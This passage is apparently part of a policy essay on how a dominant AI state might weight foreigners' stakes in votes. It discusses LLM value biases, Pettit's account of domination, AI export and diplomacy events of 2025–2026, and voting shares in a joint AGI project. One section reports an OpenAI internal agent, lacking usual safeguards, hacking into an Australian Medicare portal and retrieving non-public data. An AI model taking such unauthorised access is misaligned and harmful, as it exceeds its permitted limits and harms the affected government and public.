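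The broad order of outcomes hardly changed. The correlation between the rankings in two settings averaged 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The exchange rates were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. The rate between money and human lives varied by a factor of about 1.9. Rankings among outcomes about human lives were some of the least stable.

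A shift of that size could reverse the vote on the dam. If a model gave each foreigner a weight of 10 in one setting, dividing by 2.47 would reduce it to about 4.05 in another. The foreigners would then have about 12.1 units against the residents' 14, and the dam would pass. Most outcomes in the experiment were very unlike the effects of a dam, so the real shift might be larger or smaller. But whoever wrote the model's instructions would have some control over the weights, without changing the model or the data.

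Trhlik and colleagues also asked five models to compare 15 countries on traits such as "vibes" and how cool their people are. An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini had found a consistent preference for rich Western places. On the subjective questions, the Mistral, Qwen and Claude models favoured poorer countries instead, and all five models shifted further towards poorer countries when writing a video script than when answering the question directly. A correction based on one model in one setting could therefore make another model's bias worse.

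People can at least discover such problems in a model by asking it the same questions again, which they can't do with a judge. Trhlik and colleagues published more than 1.2 million of the models' choices so that others could check them. But a company can change a model without telling its users, so the model tested in March may not be the one that sets the weights in June.

### Can a model speak for people far away?

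A model could also estimate stakes by predicting what the affected people would say. This would be most useful for people nobody has surveyed, but predictions about them are also the hardest to check.

*Randomness, Not Representation* compared models' answers with those of people in 15 countries on questions from international opinion surveys. The models were told to answer as people from a particular country. On average, the distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the distance between people in different countries. The ratio fell to 1.94 when the researchers gave the models examples and used software to improve the instructions. On this evidence, an assessor who wanted to know what Kenyans thought would have done better to ask people in almost any other country than to ask a model. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better,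 but they would have to improve a lot to change this conclusion.

Using a model from another country may not help much. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared Chinese and American models with Chinese and American people on questions about moral values, and found that American values persisted in the Chinese models. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models ranked outcomes more similarly to each other, and suggest that this is because they learn from much of the same text. If the upstream state chose one model and the downstream state another, as each chooses an expert under the Espoo Convention, the models might give the same answer only because they had the same bias.

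Models do better at judging how serious a consequence is. *UtilityBench* (2026) compared models' rankings of 1,500 cases with those of 25 people and found a correlation of 0.71. Agreement improved as the researchers combined more judgements. This is encouraging for rough estimates, but a ranking doesn't show whether one loss is twice or five times as large as another, and the 25 people may not be representative.

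### What accuracy can't settle

Developers can correct some of these faults. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, and its political bias visibly fell. But somebody had to choose whose judgements would count as correct. The researchers built the simulated citizens from US census data, and the training would have worked much the same way with any other group.

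The same difficulty arises when a model estimates the value of an hour. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models whether a user should accept sums from $1 to $25 in return for a one-hour delay to an appointment. It changed only the user's country and covered all 193 UN members. On average, the models valued an hour at $12.20 for Europeans and $7.50 for Africans. The wording of the question also affected the estimates. With one version, Mistral Large 3 gave the maximum of $25 for every country.

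Suppose that the seven residents live in Europe and the three foreigners in Africa, and that the dam would save each resident one hour a week and cost each foreigner five. If an assessor multiplied these hours by the models' average figures for each continent, the results would be:

| Unit of measurement | For the dam | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 7 | 15 | Fails |
| Dollars, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 144.9 | 196.5 | Fails |
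| Dollars, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.2 | 34.5 | Passes |
| Dollars, GLM 5.2 | 44.1 | 16.5 | Passes |

Differences in countries' average income explain more than 80 per cent of the variation in the figures from DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2, but only about a quarter of the variation in those from Claude Haiku 4.5. So the two models whose figures let the dam pass are also the ones whose figures follow income most closely. They may be the most accurate assessors in the table if an hour is worth what a person could have earned in it, but they are the most biased if everyone's hour is worth the same. Better wage data would bring the other models' figures closer to theirs and make the dam more likely to pass.

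He and his colleagues don't say which view is right, and point out that people don't agree on what would be fair. A foreigner could show that an assessor had used the wrong wage for her country, and a court, a panel or a programmer could correct the mistake. But if she objects to measuring her time by her wage at all, she disagrees with whoever chose that measure.

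## Would a dominant AI state's measure of foreigners' stakes restate its own power?

A dominant AI state is a hypothetical state whose lead in artificial intelligence lets it make decisions that greatly affect people elsewhere who cannot restrain it. Such a state might promise to weight foreigners' votes by how much they have at stake. But if it also measured the stakes, the state they needed protection from would decide how much their votes counted. A critic could object that the weights would then reflect only the state's own power.

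No state fits the definition yet. The United States comes closest, but Chris McGuire, a former American security official, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

### How power could get into the weights

The critic argues that an assessor has to choose a baseline situation against which to measure gains and losses, decide which interests count, and get data about them. A dominant state can influence all three. If it is also the assessor, the critic concludes, a foreigner's weight will tend to reflect the state's power over him instead of what he would lose.

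The baseline's influence is easy to miss. Suppose that a foreigner's life is worth 60 units to him if the river stays as it is and 50 if the upstream state builds the dam, so his stake is 10. The state then announces that if it doesn't build the dam, it will divert the river through a canal, leaving him with 46. Each resident would have 70 units with the river untouched, 72 with the dam and 71 with the canal.

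| The vote | Residents | Foreigners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam or untouched river | 14 for the dam | 30 against | Fails by 30 to 14 |
| Dam or canal | 7 for the dam | 12 for the dam | Passes by 19 to 0 |

Every weight in the second vote is accurate. The foreigners support the dam because the state has removed the option they wanted. The untouched river would beat either project, but they can't put it on the ballot.

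Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, describes something similar in the talks that created the World Trade Organization. The existing trade agreement, the GATT, worked by consensus, so every country had a veto. Developing countries didn't want the new rules on intellectual property and services, or the weak limits on rich countries' farm subsidies. The United States and the European Community, which together produced about half of world GDP, threatened to leave the GATT and form a new agreement that included all of these. Developing countries accepted the package rather than lose what they had gained from more than forty years of negotiation.

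Suppose a country's position was worth 20 units under the old agreements, 12 under the new ones and nothing without either. Signing left it 12 units better off than refusing, but 8 units worse off than before the threat. Christiano thinks developing countries benefited from the agreement, though rich countries took most of the gains. The veto protected developing countries much less than it seemed to, because the strongest members could still change what would happen if a developing country used it.

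Christiano wants people with more at stake to have more power, but observes that in voluntary agreements they usually have less, because whoever has less at stake can more easily walk away. This may even out between equals, because people put less effort into decisions that matter little to them. It often doesn't between states, because the side with less at stake is also richer. Rich countries bring teams of lawyers and economists to trade conferences, while poor ones often can't afford more than one delegate.

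Which interests the assessor counts can affect the result as much as the baseline does. Suppose 4 of the 10 units a foreigner would lose come from crops he sells, 3 from fish his family eats and 3 from relatives having to move away. An assessor who counts only income gives him a weight of 4, and the dam passes by 14 to 12. The state may also have the only AI system that can forecast the river accurately, so nobody downstream can check even the figure for the crops.

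A powerful state may not always set weights in its own favour. In Intelsat, the United States gave up votes because it needed the other members. A state is more likely to favour itself the less it needs from the people whose stakes it measures, and a dominant AI state might need very little.

### Lying, misjudging and being able to change the rule

Suppose the upstream state publishes a weight of 4 for each foreigner when the true figure is 10. Its officials may know the true figure, or they may sincerely believe it is 4 because of a bias they don't notice. Leaked emails could expose a lie but not an honest mistake, since they would only show that the officials believed their figure. Better data from downstream might persuade officials who were honestly mistaken, but officials who lied would already know the true figure.

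The state might instead publish an accurate weight of 10 and accept that the dam has been voted down. The charge of bias would no longer apply, but the state could still lower the weight before the next vote.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination explains what is wrong with this. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that one person dominates another if he has the power to interfere in her choices as he pleases, whether or not he uses it. A slave whose kind master lets her do whatever she likes is still unfree, because she acts only with his permission. She may also learn to flatter him and avoid asking for too much, so that he gets his way without interfering.

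The foreigners could be in a similar position. If they need the weight of 10 to protect their river, they may agree to an upstream company's terms for a port, or keep quiet about a polluted stream, to avoid losing that weight. The official record would show that the weight was accurate and that the state had never changed it.

Pettit thinks that interference doesn't dominate people if they control its terms. In one of his examples, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. If the man asks for the key at once and the friend refuses, the friend interferes with him, but on terms the man set and can change. Pettit applies a similar test to government, which doesn't dominate its citizens if they share equally in controlling it. He also extends his account to relations between states. On this view, measuring the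 foreigners' stakes more accurately can't end the upstream state's domination of them. They would need some control over the rule, such as a requirement that they consent to any change in their weight.

Some critics of Pettit, including the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a power that its holder will almost certainly never use takes away very little freedom. In the dam case, the foreigners are much safer if the upstream constitution allows a change of weights only after two elections than if a minister can make one overnight. Pettit can partly agree, since he accepts that domination is less severe when interference is harder.

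If a foreigner's vote has a weight of 10 and the dam is voted down against the state's wishes, the vote hasn't restated the state's power, because the state would have built the dam if there had been no vote. But on Pettit's account, the foreigners can still make a different complaint from the critic's original one, that they won only because the state let them.

### What a weight of 4 can still do

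A biased weight would fully restate the state's power if every vote ended as it would have without the foreigners. A weight of 4 has that result when all seven residents want the dam, but not when they disagree:

| Residents for and against | Without the foreigners | With a foreign weight of 4 | Weight needed to stop the dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 0 | Passes by 14 to 0 | Passes by 14 to 12 | Above 4.67 |
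| 6 to 1 | Passes by 12 to 2 | Fails by 14 to 12 | Above 3.33 |
| 5 to 2 | Passes by 10 to 4 | Fails by 16 to 10 | Above 2 |
| 4 to 3 | Passes by 8 to 6 | Fails by 18 to 8 | Above 0.67 |

Suppose each resident has a 90 per cent chance of wanting the dam, whatever the others want. All seven then want it about 48 per cent of the time. In almost all other cases, most residents want it but the three foreigners' votes are enough to stop it, even with less than half the weight they should have. The foreigners get their way in about 52 per cent of votes, compared with well under 1 per cent if they have no vote, so even an unfairly low weight can help them a great deal.

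But the 52 per cent figure holds only if residents make up their minds independently and the state fixes the weight in advance. If the state has promised that a project will make residents rich, they may all be more likely to want it, and the foreigners then lose when they have most to fear. And if a poll shows the residents split 6 to 1 for the dam, a dishonest official can lower the foreigners' weight from 4 to 3 so that the dam passes by 12 to 11, whereas a state that honestly believes in a weight of 4 would lose the vote.

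The official has to tell a bigger lie as support for the dam falls. With the residents split 5 to 2, she needs to give each foreigner a weight below 2, so she has to claim that a foreigner would lose less from a ruined river than a resident would gain from cheap electricity. At 4 to 3, she has to claim that the foreigner would lose less than a third of what the resident would gain. Foreigners with no expertise could see that something was wrong with these figures.

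The claim that some weight is better than none therefore holds up quite well, but it assumes that the foreigners would otherwise have no say at all. Suppose an old treaty forbids the upstream state from damming the river without the foreigners' consent. If the state offers them a weight of 4 in exchange for that right, they give up a guaranteed veto for a vote that they lose whenever the residents are united. They may also lose support abroad if other countries conclude that the foreigners had a fair vote.

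### Who judged foreigners' interests in 2025 and 2026?

In the main AI disputes between countries in 2025 and 2026, a government or company with a lead in AI made decisions that affected people in other countries. None of these disputes involved a stakes-weighted vote, but some show who decided how much those people's interests mattered.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department under Joe Biden divided the world into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies could buy them almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The groups reflected American views about security, and nobody tried to measure how much each country would benefit from the chips. Spain was in the top group and Portugal was not, though a hospital in Lisbon might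 need the chips as much as one in Madrid.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rules. It argued that the rules would have held back American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The second reason suggests that foreign complaints had some effect. But the countries in the middle group had no formal say in imposing or withdrawing the limits, and the withdrawal gave them no right to the chips.

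American chip rules still affect businesses in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that rent out computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The owner of such a data centre in a third country could lose customers under a rule that neither she nor her government helped write.

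The United States has also opposed international bodies that might give other countries a say. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. At a summit of Pacific leaders on 19 November 2026, President Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The next day he announced that he and President Xi Jinping of China would create "joint guardrails, the two of us", as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. He gave no details. Trump was therefore willing to accept some limits if he agreed them with the one rival that might catch up, though a government may have good reasons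 to reject global regulation, for example if it expects the rules to be slow or badly designed.

#### The Australian portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally hacked into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was researching medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what followed, using documents that a minister released to parliament:

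| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Australian staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness in the website exists |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

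Australia therefore heard nothing for 83 days, including at least 29 after OpenAI had recorded the incident. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI wasn't responsible for the whole delay, since the warning then took nine days to reach his office. Albanese also ordered investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the breach.

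OpenAI was the first to judge the harm. It said in an email that the agent had read parts of internal files and created a small test file, but a review had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. Australia then began its own forensic investigation. Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy, Richard Marles, described its impact as "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

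The episode supports the critic's point about data, because OpenAI had records of what its agent had done while Australia didn't know there was anything to investigate. It gives less support to the charge of bias, since the two accounts of the harm were broadly similar. OpenAI is also a company, and the American government made no official estimate of Australia's losses. Even so, an accurate estimate can arrive too late to be useful. If the foreigners learned only 83 days after the vote what the dam would do to their river, they would have voted without knowing how much they had to lose.

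#### A dialogue between two powers

On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked governments to share reports of serious AI incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The signatories included Albanese and the leaders of Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

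A few days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue of their own. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country might trigger a warning. The governments had not yet agreed on a threshold. If the channel works as he expects, a breach like the Australian one would lead to a warning only if it happened in the United States or China.

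*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, accepted that the channel might make a miscalculation between the two powers less likely, but complained that "they have instead built a private room for themselves" while other countries were asking for common rules. China's foreign ministry described the dialogue as a step towards benefits for everyone and called for a central role for the UN, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Other countries could gain from the talks without taking part, since possible subjects include AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of biological weapons.

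At their November meeting, Trump and Xi also agreed that a human should be involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check this. The people most likely to be affected by such an operation may live in neither country.

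### What could hold a dominant state to the weights?

If the state has to fix a foreigner's weight before it knows how the residents will vote, it can't tailor a false weight to the polls. A formula that covers many decisions restricts it further. But the IMF's largest shareholders still control whether the IMF's formula is applied, and a dominant state would have even more control. A formula for weights also doesn't solve the problem in the canal case, because the state can change the options without changing the weights.

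The state might accept a reciprocal rule, under which it weights foreigners' losses as it would want its own people's losses weighted if the positions were reversed. It has a reason to accept if it might lose its lead. Suppose there will be one more decision. If the upstream state is still ahead, a binding rule stops its dam, and its residents lose 14 units. If the downstream state has taken the lead, the rule stops a project that would have harmed those same residents by 30 units. An upstream state that cares only about its own residents should accept the rule if the chance of losing its lead is above 14/44, or about 32 per cent, provided the new leader would also keep to the rule. A state that is sure of staying ahead has no such reason to accept. Fear of what China could do in return may help to explain why the United States agreed to an incident channel with China and not with Australia.

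An outside appeal could deal with both lies and honest mistakes. One version would borrow a method from wage disputes, in which each side proposes a figure and an arbitrator must choose whichever is closer to her own estimate, so neither side gains by exaggerating wildly. If she thinks a foreigner's weight should be 10, the upstream state has to propose less than 4.67 to get its dam, and the foreigners can beat that with any proposal from 5 to 15.

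But an arbitrator only helps if the state obeys it. In 1984, Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and supporting rebels against its government. When the Court decided that it could hear the case, the United States stopped taking part and later withdrew its general consent to the Court's jurisdiction. In 1986 the Court ruled largely in Nicaragua's favour, but Nicaragua couldn't enforce the judgment, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

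If the dominant state is a democracy, its own courts and journalists may do better. A newspaper could publish the memo in which an official admits that the true weight is 10, and a judge could order the government to follow its own formula. These checks are weaker when most citizens benefit from the error, because a parliament can change the formula. They tend to work best for people with votes. KJZZ reports that in the midterm elections, American voters from both parties opposed the unlimited growth of data centres. Trump still wanted the centres, but advised communities to make the companies pay.

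The documents about the Medicare breach became public because an Australian senator, Fatima Payman, asked for them. Foreigners may therefore get more help from their own parliament than from the dominant state's, though their own parliament can release only what its government has.

Each of these checks depends on the state having a reason to respect it. Suppose that breaking the rule once gains the state g units, while other countries' cooperation is worth b units a year and ends for good if it breaks the rule. If the state values each year's benefits at a fraction d of the previous year's, it does better to keep the rule when

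g < bd / (1 − d)

If d is 0.9, the right-hand side is 9b. Building the dam would give the residents 14 units, so the state keeps the rule only if b, the yearly value of cooperation, is more than about 1.56 units. A growing lead in AI could lower b, because the state would need less from other countries.

Christiano suggests that weaker states can improve their position by forming coalitions, sharing information and bringing hard bargaining into the open, where powerful states may worry about their reputation. Suppose four downstream countries each provide cooperation worth 0.5 units a year. One alone can threaten a loss of 4.5 units over time, which isn't enough to stop the dam. Together they can threaten a loss of 18, but if the upstream state buys off one of them, the threat falls to 13.5 and the dam goes ahead. Christiano says rich countries did something similar in the trade talks, using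 small side payments to detach developing countries from their coalitions one by one.

The leaders who signed the September call have more to bargain with than one might infer from these numbers. One of them is the prime minister of the Netherlands, home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The leaders didn't threaten in the call to withhold anything, and doing so would hurt the Netherlands too. Such a threat might also lose force each year if the United States or China learned to build the machines itself.

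### Votes in a joint AI project

Some researchers would give other countries votes over AI through a jointly owned project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, recommends the satellite consortium Intelsat as one model to consider. It doesn't claim that a joint project is the right approach, and it leaves membership, voting shares and enforcement to future work.

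Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively proposes that a small group of democracies found a project with a monopoly on developing AGI. The project would make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Each member's votes would depend on its share of the equity, of which the United States would hold 52 per cent.

With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States would win every vote that needed a simple majority. As at the IMF, a higher threshold would make it harder for the largest member to pass its own proposals. If a decision needed two-thirds of the votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points from other members, and members with a little over 33.3 points could block it. Blocking would take about 70 per cent of the other members' combined 48 points, so a few American allies could prevent it.

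A 52 per cent share for the United States is far from any obvious measure of its stakes. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, and AGI could transform or endanger everyone's life. Allocating votes by equity favours rich countries because they can pay more. People in countries outside the project would have no votes, even though its monopoly would stop their governments from building a rival. They might still prefer this project to an American one in which no other country had votes, because its other members could at least learn what the United States was doing and object.

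Christiano allows that power can be more unequal than stakes if this helps the international community to make good decisions efficiently. A defender of the 52 per cent could argue that the United States wouldn't join without it, and that a joint project without the leading country would achieve little. But the share the United States can demand depends on how well it would do alone. Suppose that a joint project would be worth 100 units. Without an agreement, the United States would get 40 units from building AGI alone, and the other countries together would get 10. If the two sides divide the remaining 50 units equally, the United States ends up with 65 and the others with 35. If they instead negotiate a few years later, when the United States has a larger lead and would get 80 units alone while the others would get 5, the same method gives the United States 87.5 units and the others 12.5.

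The other countries would therefore do better to settle the shares while the United States still needed them. They would also need a way to stop it from leaving once its lead had grown. The proposal would spread control over the computers and the trained system among the members, so that no single country could take them. In November 2026, however, Trump promised reporters that American companies would not be allowed to build data centres abroad. If he keeps this promise, all of those companies' new computers will be in the United States, and other members of a joint project would have only the agreement to rely on.
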